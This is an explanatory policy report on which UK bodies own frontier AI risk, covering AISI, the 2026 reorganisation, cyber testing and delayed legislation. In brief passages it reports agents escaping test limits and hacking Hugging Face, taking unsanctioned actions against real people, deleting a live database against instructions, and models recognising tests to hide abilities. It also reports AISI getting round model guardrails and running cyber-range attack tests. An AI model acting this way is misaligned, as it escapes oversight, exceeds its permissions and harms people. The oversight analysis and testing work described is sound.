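# How the UK, the EU and China assign government ownership of frontier AI risk

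## What it means for a government to own a risk from frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the agents that developers build on them. An agent is a system that plans and carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line, with little human help. The United Kingdom, the European Union and China all treat some of the risks from these systems as a matter for government, but they organise the work very differently. Comparing them requires the concept of a risk owner, which is the public body that must assess a risk, act on it and answer for the result.

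A government body owns a risk when it is accountable for managing it, even if it cannot prevent it. The UK government makes one named person, the senior responsible owner, accountable overall for managing risk throughout a large project, and expects the plans to allow even for outside events that this person cannot control. Similarly, a health ministry cannot stop a virus from mutating, but it is clearly responsible for watching for mutations, ordering vaccines and explaining any shortage. It is much less clear who is responsible for several of the risks from frontier AI.

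### Which systems, and which risks

A definition of frontier AI has to change as the frontier moves. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), from the World Internet Conference, defines frontier AI by capability, with no fixed threshold for a model's size or the computing power used to train it. (The Conference is based in China, and its AI safety programme has one leader in Beijing and one in Cambridge.) Under this definition, whether a model counts as frontier AI also depends on the tools and permissions it has. This approach is sensible, but somebody has to test a model before the definition can be applied, whereas a regulator can check a computing figure before any testing.

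The most familiar risk is misuse, in which a person uses a model for a cyber, chemical or biological attack. Much of the concern is about novices, who may have the motive but lack the skill. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a synthesis that world leaders initiated at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices in developing biological weapons. This does not show that any novice has succeeded. The evidence on cyber attacks is more direct. Frontier models have carried out multi-step attacks on their own in controlled test networks, as the World Internet Conference notes, although those networks had no active defences. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models and advises government, found that the length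 of cyber task AI could complete unaided was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it put the doubling time at under five months, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*.

Loss of control is a situation in which an AI system acts outside its instructions and people cannot reliably correct or stop it. A system can act outside its instructions while people are still able to stop it. According to the *Incident Report* from the AI Security Institute (AISI), agents under test there in July 2026 took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs, but staff contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. It is an open question whether people could still step in with much stronger systems. In a November letter to the prime minister, quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace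 human control, calls for global action*, AISI wrote that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for such systems.

A wrong output, a badly set permission or an outage at one supplier can cause failures across essential services if other organisations depend on it, even without an attacker or an AI agent acting outside its instructions. The World Internet Conference cites a warning from the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system: a few suppliers provide most of the specialised chips, cloud services and pretrained models behind generative AI, so one disruption could hit many financial institutions at once. The kinds of risk also overlap. In July 2025 a coding agent deleted a company's live database although the user had asked it to pause changes, which was both a small loss of control and a small service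 failure.

Bengio and colleagues use "systemic" for broad social harms, such as damage to jobs and human autonomy, while the EU's AI Act uses it for a legal class of large-scale harm from the most capable models.

### Five functions of an owner

Owning a risk from frontier AI involves five tasks for a government: assessing the risk, deciding how much of it is acceptable, compelling developers to act, responding to an incident, and answering to a legislature or political leadership. One body can do all five, or each task can go to a different body.

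Assessment means finding out what a model can do, who could use it for harm and how likely that is. It takes access to the model and people who know how to test it. It is also getting harder. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability can go undetected until after release.

After a risk has been assessed, someone still has to decide how much of it to accept. The UK government's *Risk Appetite Guidance Note* (2021) separates risk appetite, the level of risk at which an organisation aims to operate, from risk tolerance, the level at which it is willing to operate. With frontier AI, companies have made much of this judgement themselves. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that on 30 November 2026 the American developer Anthropic put off training its next model by at least six weeks and announced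 a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones. No government set the length of either delay. The same day, the heads of OpenAI argued that society should decide how far AI may surpass human abilities, but they left open how such a limit would be enforced and what part governments would play, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

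A government compels a developer when it makes the developer hand over information, run a test, add a safeguard or withdraw a model, whether or not the developer wants to. Also on 30 November, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them independent testing by AISI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, mentions no penalty for companies that decline. That evening Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an outline for legislation that would go further if it became law. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, it includes independent safety testing, with government authority to block models deemed unsafe. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues found that most risk management was still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions were starting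 to turn some practices into law.

Responding begins once harm is under way or looks imminent. Someone has to learn of it, warn others, contain it and decide when it is over. A World Internet Conference study of 24 countries found that most were relatively well prepared in institutions and organisation, but fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The study relies on public information up to 31 August 2026, so it would miss secret work by security services. Even so, governments seem to have found it easier to set up bodies than to make sure those bodies hear about incidents.

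Answering means that someone outside the owner can ask what it knew, what it did and why it did not do more. In a parliamentary system, the legislature asks these questions, usually in public. Burnham, for example, gave his warning about AI to the Liaison Committee, which brings together the chairs of House of Commons committees. In a one-party state, the leadership asks them, mostly behind closed doors. Questioning is harder when the other functions are divided among several bodies. After the UK government reorganised its departments in July 2026, the chair of the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee had to write to three of them about the change (*Letter from Chair of SITC re Machinery of government*, 2026).

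The World Internet Conference argues that responsibility should reflect each actor's actual control over models and their uses, its access to information and its ability to respond. On the day a new model comes out, the developer has nearly all of the control and information, so a government that applied this rule literally would leave most of the risk with the company. To own the risk itself, the government has to acquire control and information that it does not start with.

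### A water utility

Suppose a company with no staff in the country releases a new model after its own tests find nothing alarming. Three weeks later, a university group finds that volunteers with no background in industrial control systems can use the model to break into a replica of a water company's network and change the chemical dosing. Nobody has attacked a real utility yet. This case is hypothetical, but the UK's National Cyber Security Centre has said the country should prepare for an AI-powered attack on its critical infrastructure within two years, The Straits Times reported.

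First, someone has to assess the finding by repeating the experiment and working out how much the model helped the volunteers beyond what they could have got from a search engine. That takes close access to the model, preferably with its safety filters off, and knowledge of how real water companies protect their plants. An AI testing body may have the access, but a water regulator or a cyber security agency is more likely to have the knowledge. These bodies need to know which of them should contact the other, and the university group needs to know whom to tell in the first place.

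Suppose the answer is that the model raises a novice's chance of success from one in a thousand to one in fifty. Someone then has to decide whether that is too much, given that the same model helps the water company's engineers find their own weak points and helps hospitals and software firms with unrelated work. A minister, a regulator applying a threshold in law, or a committee of security officials could make that decision. If none of them does, the developer's decision to keep the model on sale stands.

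If the risk is too high, someone has to compel the developer to block the dangerous requests or withdraw the model. The developer has no office to visit and may dispute the experiment. If it has published the model's weights (the trained numbers that let anyone run a copy), withdrawing the model will not remove copies that people have already downloaded. An official could instead order water companies to disconnect their control systems from the internet, but that power applies to a different industry and probably belongs to a different ministry.

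When the attack comes, the first sign is an odd reading at a water treatment works, and the engineers who see it have no particular reason to think of AI. Somebody has to shut off the supply, tell people not to drink the water and get the intruder out. Somebody also has to connect the reading with the university's warning and alert every other utility. I would expect officials to miss this step.

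Water, health, police, cyber and AI officials can all have a part in managing a risk from frontier AI, and one of them has to be in charge. The UK names a lead government department in advance for a given kind of emergency.

Someone then has to explain why nothing changed between the warning and the attack. The AI testers could truthfully say that they passed the finding on, the water regulator that its remit never covered AI, and the minister that the company was abroad.

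### Four kinds of gap

An ownership gap is a failure in this chain, and it comes in four kinds.

A risk may have no owner, as is often the case when the risk is new. In the water case, this would happen if the AI testers' remit covered only the model and the water regulator's covered only the treatment works, leaving no one responsible for novices using a model. A government can close the gap on paper by naming an owner.

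A risk may also have several owners who each rely on another to act. For example, the testers might assume that the cyber agency has warned the utilities, while the agency assumes that the testers have got the developer to fix the model. This is harder to spot from outside than a risk with no owner, because every role on the organisation chart is filled. Adding another body can make the problem worse.

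Some risk owners know about the danger but have no legal power, so they can only ask companies to cooperate. This may work well for years, until a company refuses. Stuart Harvey, who runs the firm Datactic, told ITPro that the UK should not need the laboratories' permission to look inside their work, and should consider making transparency a condition of operating in the country.

An owner may also have the power to order a model's withdrawal but lack the information to tell which model to withdraw, or the staff to find out. Funding is a rough guide to how exposed a body is to this problem. AISI's American counterpart gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's budget, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. But a well-funded body can lose staff too. When Burnham abolished AISI's parent department in July 2026, the institute's chair,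 Ian Hogarth, warned that civil servants leave when faced with random reorganisations, as reported in Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*. The Institute for Government, a think tank, also expected uncertainty and a loss of focus. Both were predictions, not records of departures, but they suggest how a gap could open while a body's formal duties stay the same.

### Where the developers are

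Most frontier developers are American or Chinese. When Burnham wanted to press the industry in November 2026, he spoke to Amodei and to Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, and planned to speak to Sam Altman of OpenAI. Amodei and Altman run American companies, and Google DeepMind is a London laboratory owned by one. The EU has developers of its own, such as Mistral in France, but it also deals mainly with foreign firms, while China deals mainly with Chinese ones.

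This matters because a government's powers are strongest over people, offices and equipment on its own territory. In the water case, it can inspect the utility at short notice. The UK's planned Cyber Security and Resilience Bill covers organisations like the utility. According to the Prime Minister's Office, it would toughen the rules for services such as health, energy and water, extend them to data centres and managed IT providers, and require serious attacks to be reported within 24 hours. The office does not list AI developers among the organisations covered.

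A government can influence a foreign developer mainly by controlling access to its domestic market. A large market makes this influence strong, but the company can choose not to sell its model there, and an attacker can still use the model from somewhere else. Chinese ministries have less of this difficulty with Chinese companies, whose managers and offices are within their reach. Some of the difference between the three systems therefore comes from geography rather than the design of their institutions.

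As of December 2026, the UK relies on AISI, an expert institute without regulatory powers. In July, the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* placed AISI under that department, which is at the centre of government. The EU relies on the AI Office, a part of the European Commission that has legal powers over providers of general-purpose AI models but no authority over national security. China divides the work among several ministries and regulators under the leadership of the Communist Party.

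## The UK model of an expert institute at the centre of government

The institute that now sits in the Cabinet Office began in 2023 as a taskforce, with £100 million in funding and the technology investor Ian Hogarth as chair. That November Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, hosted an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, and his government turned the taskforce into a lasting body, the AI Safety Institute. A speaker in a House of Lords debate, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 8th January 2026* (2026), recalled that the institute's job was to test new types of AI before and after release.

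Peter Kyle, technology secretary under Keir Starmer, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. In *AI Security Institute*, a written statement to Parliament, Kyle (2025) argued that the new name suited what the team had always worked on. He listed chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and left bias and discrimination to other teams in his department. He kept loss of control in the institute's remit, citing a warning that risks could come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. He also announced a criminal misuse team that would work with the Home Office, partnerships with defence and cyber security bodies, and a leading role in testing models from any country.

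In July 2026 a third prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished the institute's parent, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office. None of these changes needed an Act of Parliament, because no Act had created the institute. It was therefore quick to set up and easy to adapt, but a prime minister could also close it about as easily as Burnham moved it.

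### What AISI can do, and what it cannot order

In June 2026 the AI Security Institute listed more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year in funding and priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion. Its senior scientists had led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and its interim director came from GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. By November it had permanent leaders, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, who signed that month's letter to the prime minister as directors (de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*).

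AISI may get more money. The Prime Minister's Office said the November 2026 Budget set aside another £500 million for testing frontier AI, for AI-powered cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils, but it did not give AISI's share.

AISI's staff test how far a model can help with a cyber attack, how easily someone can get round its safeguards, and whether it could copy itself or carry out AI research on its own. They also study how people might keep control of a system that does not fully share their aims. AISI gives away much of its testing software, including a tool called Inspect, and reports its findings to ministers and allied governments. It also has more than £15 million for grants to outside researchers.

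All of this work is assessment, the first of an owner's five functions. AISI cannot compel developers to act. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by a cross-party group of MPs, describes AISI's work as invaluable but notes that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that developers will hand over new models before release or disclose incidents. If AISI judges a model too dangerous and the developer disagrees, the developer can still release it.

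Peers argued over such a case in June 2026. One said that AISI had found ways round the safety guardrails of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos, before their launch, some of which might let a user extract instructions for making dangerous substances. The peer said Anthropic had released the models anyway. According to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, the minister confirmed that AISI had tested both before launch. This is one peer's account, and testers find some weakness in nearly every model, so the release was not necessarily reckless. But Anthropic alone made the decision, and nobody in the British government had to agree that the remaining risk was acceptable.

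### Who does what since July 2026

DSIT had held most AI policy in one place. The Cabinet Office published the new division of work on 22 July 2026.

| Department | Relevant work since July 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Cabinet Office | AISI; AI strategy; use of AI across the public sector |
| Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST) | Science and innovation policy; support for new industries; national security checks on investments |
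| Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) | Online safety; disinformation; telecoms; digital identity; the Government Digital Service |

A single frontier model can concern all three. If it helps users break into networks, AISI should detect this. If people use it to flood social media with fake videos, DCMS is responsible. If a foreign investor wants to buy the British firm that makes a component for it, BIST runs the security check. Responsibility for these checks left the Cabinet Office in the same reorganisation that brought AISI into it.

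Burnham created an Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet within the Cabinet Office. The new office contains No. 10, AISI and a new AI Taskforce. The Taskforce's remit is to transform public services and increase growth, according to the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026). The same office therefore now promotes AI and watches for its dangers.

Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, holds his post jointly in the Cabinet Office and BIST. He was previously a junior minister in DSIT and now attends Cabinet. LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* reports that Burnham told MPs in November he "had to be persuaded" to have AI represented there and was now extremely relieved that he had agreed.

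It is less clear who runs the Taskforce. Lord Vallance, a former chief scientific adviser who had just left his job as science minister, chairs it and reports directly to the prime minister. The Cabinet Office announced that Narayan would lead it, and that it would report to him and to the Cabinet Secretary, Antonia Romeo, the country's most senior civil servant. In August a civil servant, Ollie Ilott, became the director general leading it, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026). Perhaps Narayan provides political direction, Ilott manages the staff and Vallance advises as chair. That would be normal in Whitehall, but an outsider with an urgent warning might reasonably contact any of the three.

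The prime minister also has a post for a personal adviser on AI, which appears to be empty. Jade Leung held it until the end of September 2026 while also serving as AISI's chief technology officer, so the person briefing the prime minister helped run the testing. She left both full-time jobs for personal reasons and became AISI's vice-chair and the Taskforce's security adviser, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), which promised a successor "in due course". Burnham was still looking on 22 October, according to EconoTimes' *Burnham Seeks AI and Economic Advisers for Downing Street* (2026), which relayed a report in The Guardian. The government does not seem to have named anyone by early December. The job may also have changed, as The Guardian described an adviser who would prepare for AI's effect on work, particularly for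 new graduates, and advise on frontier AI and public services.

On 30 November Burnham added a Cabinet committee on AI, which he chairs. Cabinet committees' decisions bind the whole government, so ministers can now use this one to settle how much risk from frontier AI the country should accept, although it is also meant to pursue AI's opportunities.

### The case for an institute without powers

AISI describes itself as "like a startup in the government", with the authority of a state and the agility of a private company. Defenders of the model point first to its researchers, who come from the same small field as the developers' staff and can argue with them on technical points. AISI claims that in return it gets "privileged access" to the way companies develop their models. A company has less reason to route every question through its lawyers when the body asking cannot fine it.

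There is some evidence that the UK model works. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, told MPs in October that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Few governments can do that. But he also described weeks of talks with the laboratories and the US government to "retain access" to models before release, which suggests this access had been in doubt.

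The second argument is speed. A regulator usually has to consult on its rules, hear a company's objections and be ready to defend its decisions in court. AISI can design a new test when a new danger appears and tell a minister the result the same day. For the speaker in the January 2026 Lords debate, the institute "provides the safety check on new technology without stunting innovation". (The same speaker went on to complain that the government had stalled on regulation.)

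Since July 2026, defenders of the UK model have also been able to cite AISI's direct line to the prime minister. AISI's letter on loss of control reached Burnham on Sunday 29 November. The next day he read parts of it aloud to the Liaison Committee, including the conclusion that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", which AISI believed while "highly uncertain". He called the institute "a global asset" and credited Sunak with founding it, according to the transcript in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, published by Liam Byrne (2026), who chairs the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. A regulator's warning would be very unlikely to reach Parliament within a day and be read out by the head of government.

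But the letter arrived just after a cyber attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which Burnham believed AI tools had enabled. The Week's round-up of press opinion, *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, quotes the commentator Tom Ough, who thought it had taken both the attack and the letter to get the prime minister "truly exercised". The value of direct access also depends on the prime minister's interest in AI. The Financial Times, quoted in the same round-up, recalled that AI had seemed a "largely peripheral" issue for Burnham when he took office in July.

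The government's favourite precedent is the Covid-19 Vaccines Taskforce, which the Cabinet Office cites as proof of what "an empowered unit, with clear accountability to the Prime Minister" can do. The comparison suits the AI Taskforce's work on public services fairly well, but it suits AISI less well. The vaccine team had money to spend and dealt with companies that wanted to sell, whereas AISI may one day have to ask a company to hold back a product that is ready to sell.

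### The argument over abolishing DSIT

Dunlop's comment piece for the Institute for Government, *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, is the fullest criticism of the July reorganisation. She admits that DSIT, which Sunak set up in 2023, struggled at first to influence other departments. But she argues that it could consider AI "in the round", alongside other new technologies and the government's own digital strategy, and that it was becoming established when Burnham broke it up.

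Dunlop's most specific complaint is about the minister, Narayan, who used to have one department behind him and now works across two. Neither contains the Government Digital Service, which moved to DCMS along with the government's in-house team for building AI tools. The Cabinet Office therefore leads on getting the public sector to use AI, while the engineers who might do it work in another department. Dunlop also points out that the digital service struggled to change other departments when it was in the Cabinet Office.

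Raconteur reported that Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, called the decision "a big mistake" that would waste valuable time. Industry estimates in the same article put the delay at up to six months. Clifford has since taken a senior role at Anthropic. In September, the chair of the Commons science committee objected that this conflicted with his position as head of a public research funder (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). The conflict is a reason for caution about his views on regulating developers, but much less so about his claim that breaking up a department wastes time.

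The government's reply was mainly about growth. Baroness Smith of Basildon, the leader of the House of Lords, told peers that technology and innovation "are not separate sectors of our economy", but the foundation of all future industry, culture and public services, according to an account of the changes by Penketh of the computing institute BCS. Jonathan Reynolds, who runs BIST, said the move would bring technology closer to industrial policy, and Narayan promised to act quickly. The government could also point out that AI had a minister at the Cabinet table for the first time.

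This addresses where science policy belongs better than it addresses Dunlop's question about how three departments would coordinate. But on AISI alone, the government has the stronger case so far. The institute moved closer to the centre of government and kept its work together, and four months later its warning changed the prime minister's priorities. It is harder to judge whether Hogarth was right that reorganisation drives staff away. AISI claimed "100+" technical staff in June, and Narayan gave Parliament a figure of "more than 100" in October. Both figures are too rough to reveal a loss of ten or twenty people, and losing ten good researchers would hurt a team this size.

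The reorganisation also complicated Parliament's scrutiny of AISI. Commons committees mostly shadow departments, and the committee that has examined AISI most closely in 2026 is appointed to scrutinise BIST, where AISI does not sit. On 7 September its chair complained to AISI's director that a request for a meeting, made in July, had gone unconfirmed for almost two months, and that AISI had then offered a date when MPs would be away (Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*). From its new place at the centre of government, AISI answered the prime minister much faster than it answered MPs, though a summer recess and the change of department may explain much of the delay. AISI gave evidence on 13 October, alongside senior officials, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*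 (2026).

### The law that has not arrived

AISI has worked without a law for longer than planned. Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised binding regulation for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful AI models, and the King's Speech that July repeated the aim in vaguer terms, but no bill followed.

By April 2026 ministers were instead stressing regulation at the point of use. When an MP asked whether the government should require independent safety assessments before anyone develops AI with dangerous offensive capabilities, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied that the "vast majority" of AI systems should be regulated at the point of use, and that AISI's role was to build the evidence on risks. This approach makes sense for software that reads hospital scans, because a health regulator already oversees the hospital. It does little about a model that can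 help someone attack a water company, because the attacker won't seek a regulator's approval. The phrase "vast majority" left room for exceptions, and the models in the manifesto promise are the obvious candidates.

Pressure for binding rules grew over the summer. In a debate on 4 June, a peer asked for a law setting out broad principles such as transparency and accountability, and for businesses to appoint officers responsible for AI (Parallel Parliament, 2026). In the exchange about Fable 5 and Mythos, the critic of Anthropic wanted a much more specific measure, a power for AISI to delay or prevent a launch. In July, OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data. The science committee's chair asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still enough. Narayan (2026) told Byrne on 23 September that the government was keeping "the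 full range of potential interventions under consideration".

On 18 November, Byrne's committee called for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator, separate from AISI, with power to pause risky training, prohibit a release or suspend a service, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. Two days later, the government responded to an earlier call for legislation from the Joint Committee on Human Rights by emphasising the role of existing specialist regulators.

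The latest position on an AI bill comes from Burnham's appearance on 30 November, when he indicated that countries should agree common principles first. He hopes the G20 group of large economies will do so at a summit in Manchester in November 2027, but he accepted that governments might have to act sooner. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, already before Parliament, could include some extra requirements, though he acknowledged that it does not cover the wider problem. The government had no timetable for a dedicated law as of 2 December 2026, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

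A reasonable argument for this order is that foreign developers would find it harder to avoid a rule shared by many large markets than a British one. But the 2024 promise did not depend on other countries, and AI changes a lot in a year. At the pace AISI reported in February 2026, the length of cyber tasks that models can complete unaided will more than quadruple between Burnham's hearing and the Manchester summit.

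A statute could make a modest change by giving AISI a permanent legal footing without obliging developers to do anything. It would set out the institute's duties, perhaps including a requirement to report to Parliament. A future prime minister who found AISI's warnings inconvenient would then need Parliament's consent to close it.

The larger change would be to place legal duties on developers. Companies would have to provide models for testing and report incidents, and a public body could stop a release. The British arrangement lacks these powers, though they would not reach every foreign developer or recall weights that people have already copied. Someone would also have to set the legal limit. Companies currently apply different safety thresholds, and the committee wants ministers to define unacceptable harms using evidence from AISI.

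Binding powers would probably erode some of the trust that defenders value. The committee would therefore keep the two jobs in separate bodies, with AISI remaining the scientific partner and the regulator giving the orders. This helps, but probably less than it seems to, because the regulator would depend on AISI's findings and developers would know that anything they showed AISI could support an order to stop. On the other hand, developers could no longer refuse AISI access.

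## The UK institute's links with intelligence, defence and cyber security

AISI's staff know AI models well, but the government's experts on how hostile states break into networks or how nerve agents are made mostly work elsewhere. The main public account of AISI's links with them is a letter that Kyle (2025) sent to the chair of the Commons science committee when he renamed the institute. He named most of the partners and roughly described their shared work. He did not say what secret material they exchange, if any, so outsiders can only infer that from what each partner does.

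### What passes between AISI and its partners

The best-documented link is with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of GCHQ that advises organisations on defending their networks. The NCSC handled more than 200 nationally significant cyber incidents in 2025, twice as many as the year before, according to Computer Weekly's *UK to build ‘national cyber shield’ to protect against AI cyber threats*.

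On 1 December 2026 AISI published test results from Zero Energy, a practice network that imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the NCSC helped review the network's security design. AISI gave each model a connection to the network but no passwords, and told it to take administrative control of the research systems. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a cost of $168. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

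AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was watching the network for intruders, and a mistake in the router's settings gave the models an easier start than AISI intended. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, therefore warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But he also cited the result in urging organisations to fix flaws within hours rather than days and to take old systems offline if they cannot patch them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. So the NCSC brings knowledge of network defence to AISI's tests and turns the results into advice. It may well also share secret intelligence about attackers who use AI, but that is an inference.

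Less is public about the institute's link with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the Ministry of Defence's science organisation. Kyle wrote that the two bodies work together to assess the "dual-use scientific capabilities" of advanced AI, meaning knowledge that is useful both for ordinary research and for weapons, but he did not describe any test. A plausible division of labour is that AISI gets a model to produce instructions and Dstl's specialists judge whether they would work, a judgement few software engineers could make.

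AISI's criminal misuse team researches crime and security with the Home Office. Kyle did not mention investigations, so the team probably tells officials which crimes AI is making easier rather than helping police catch criminals.

Kyle's letter refers only to "the national security community" and does not name the National Security Secretariat, the Cabinet Office team that coordinates security policy for the prime minister and senior ministers. AISI has been in the same department as the secretariat since July 2026, so the two probably exchange warnings, but this is an inference from their shared department rather than from a published agreement. The letter's omission of the secretariat is only weak evidence that they do not, because much of the secretariat's work is confidential.

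### Which minister acts on a warning

Suppose AISI reports that a new model has a dangerous capability. The minister who should respond depends on the kind of danger.

Three ministers share the work of defending against cyber attacks. Dan Jarvis, the security minister, leads a cross-government programme to strengthen cyber defences, including against AI. Liz Lloyd is the cyber minister in DCMS, which took over cyber policy in July 2026. In October Narayan, the AI minister, announced that the three would jointly lead the use of frontier AI to find weaknesses in government systems, Infosecurity Magazine reported.

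Jarvis leads the wider programme, so he appears to be responsible for responding to a cyber warning. His measures protect the possible victims of an attack but do not restrain the model. In April 2026 he asked leading AI companies to help the government build cyber defences, according to the Cabinet Office's *Call to action for AI companies to work with UK Government*, but he could not have ordered them to hold back a product.

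Some people in the industry worried that the July reorganisation would make this harder. Grace Carter of the software company Elastic asked whether AI and cyber policy could stay coordinated in different departments, and what the split would mean for AISI and the NCSC, which rely on close cooperation (SC Media UK's *How The UK’s Recent Cabinet Changes Could Impact Cybersecurity*). The Zero Energy results suggest that the two bodies' technical staff were still cooperating well five months later. The results are weaker evidence of coordination between ministers, who have not yet disagreed publicly about how to respond to a warning.

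The minister responsible for chemical and biological risks is much harder to identify. The 2026 Budget included £165 million for a National AI Biosecurity Initiative, but Professional Security's *Budget comments* names neither a minister in charge nor a body to run it. A few days earlier, the government had announced £100 million, probably as part of the same initiative, for a national AI Biosecurity Lab that will use AI to detect and track biological threats. AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* quotes Narayan in support of the package. This suggests he has a role, but it does not show that he decides what happens when a model gives good advice on growing a pathogen.

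Which minister would decide may depend on how the harm would come about. The Home Office would have a strong claim to lead on a terrorist plot, and the health department on an outbreak. But when AISI finds that a model could help someone make a weapon, there is no plot or outbreak yet. Officials may know which minister would decide at that point, but this was not in the October announcements.

The AI minister has the best claim to handle loss-of-control incidents. Narayan told Parliament in October that officials were planning for incidents caused by AI agents, and that ministers might strengthen the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to cover the risk. The Budget provided £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate and respond when agents act outside human control. Professional Security does not say which minister will be responsible for the unit.

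In its November letter, AISI looked beyond single incidents and said that the prospect of AI improving itself without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months", The Straits Times reported. Better incident plans would not stop such self-improvement. Any decision about how fast companies should develop AI would fall to Burnham, who received the letter and chairs the Cabinet committee on AI. Responsibility for loss of control in general therefore sits at the top of government, but no minister has been publicly identified as responsible for the new unit that would deal with a rogue agent.

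### The security minister's programme and the delayed plan

Jarvis's programme is supposed to have a published strategy, the National Cyber Action Plan, but the government had not published it as of 3 December 2026. The Cabinet Office said that day, in *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* (2026), that Jarvis would launch it the following week.

The National Cyber Action Plan has missed several publication dates. Martin (2026), in *UK's long-awaited National Cyber Action Plan delayed again*, traces it to a national cyber strategy due by the end of 2025. The plan was close to publication in July, but officials postponed it when Starmer resigned and then missed a new target of mid-November. Martin's sources expected it on 9 December. In November a House of Lords committee said the government "appears complacent" about potentially catastrophic risks, including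 cyber attacks from Russia, China and Iran.

This plan is separate from the Government Cyber Action Plan, which DSIT published on 6 January 2026 and which covers the public sector's own systems. The published plan came with more than £210 million and a new Government Cyber Unit to coordinate departments, according to DSIT's *New cyber action plan to tackle threats and strengthen public services*. The unpublished plan is meant to protect the wider economy as well.

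The government has said the new plan will include a ban on ransom payments by public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure to criminals who lock or steal their data. Medium and large businesses will have to report such attacks. Both measures need a National Security Bill, which Martin says ministers expect to introduce in 2027. Enforcement of the separate Cyber Security and Resilience Bill is not expected until 2028. The plan may therefore appear in December without changing anyone's legal duties for some time.

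Funding is arriving before legislation. The Budget set aside £60 million for the first phase of Cyber Shield, a system of AI agents that would find and fix weaknesses in government and critical infrastructure networks. The NCSC gets £70 million for a centre that will use AI to find vulnerabilities. AISI gets £120 million over four years. Spread evenly, that would add £30 million a year to the £66 million it reported in June.

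This funding would improve Britain's defences against an attacker who uses a frontier model, but it does not determine who decides whether the model should be on sale.

### Using frontier AI on the government's own code

The government has also started using frontier models to defend itself. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre (GC3), which the NCSC and DSIT created, ran the first of two pilots as a series of weekly hackathons. Staff used AI models to scan public code from nine departments. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Finds 400+ Vulnerabilities in AI Hackathons*, GC3 let each team build its own tools and then developed the approaches that worked best. The teams found more than 400 vulnerabilities, or flaws an attacker might be able to use.

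AISI collaborated on the pilot, according to its *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, which describes a similar exercise on the institute's own research platform. Departments checked the models' findings and fixed the critical flaws, according to Digital Watch's *UK evaluates frontier AI for operational cybersecurity applications*. Public code was a sensible place to start because an attacker with the same model could scan it too. The organisers planned to move on to private code.

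Narayan told Parliament that by October the two pilots had found and addressed 1,352 vulnerabilities in 548 code repositories (the stores where programmers keep a project's code) across 18 departments. Narayan did not say how many were serious. On the same day, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) called them "potential" vulnerabilities, so the total may include flaws that nobody could have exploited. The pilots show that frontier models can quickly find a lot of code to repair, but not how much harder the 18 departments have become to attack.

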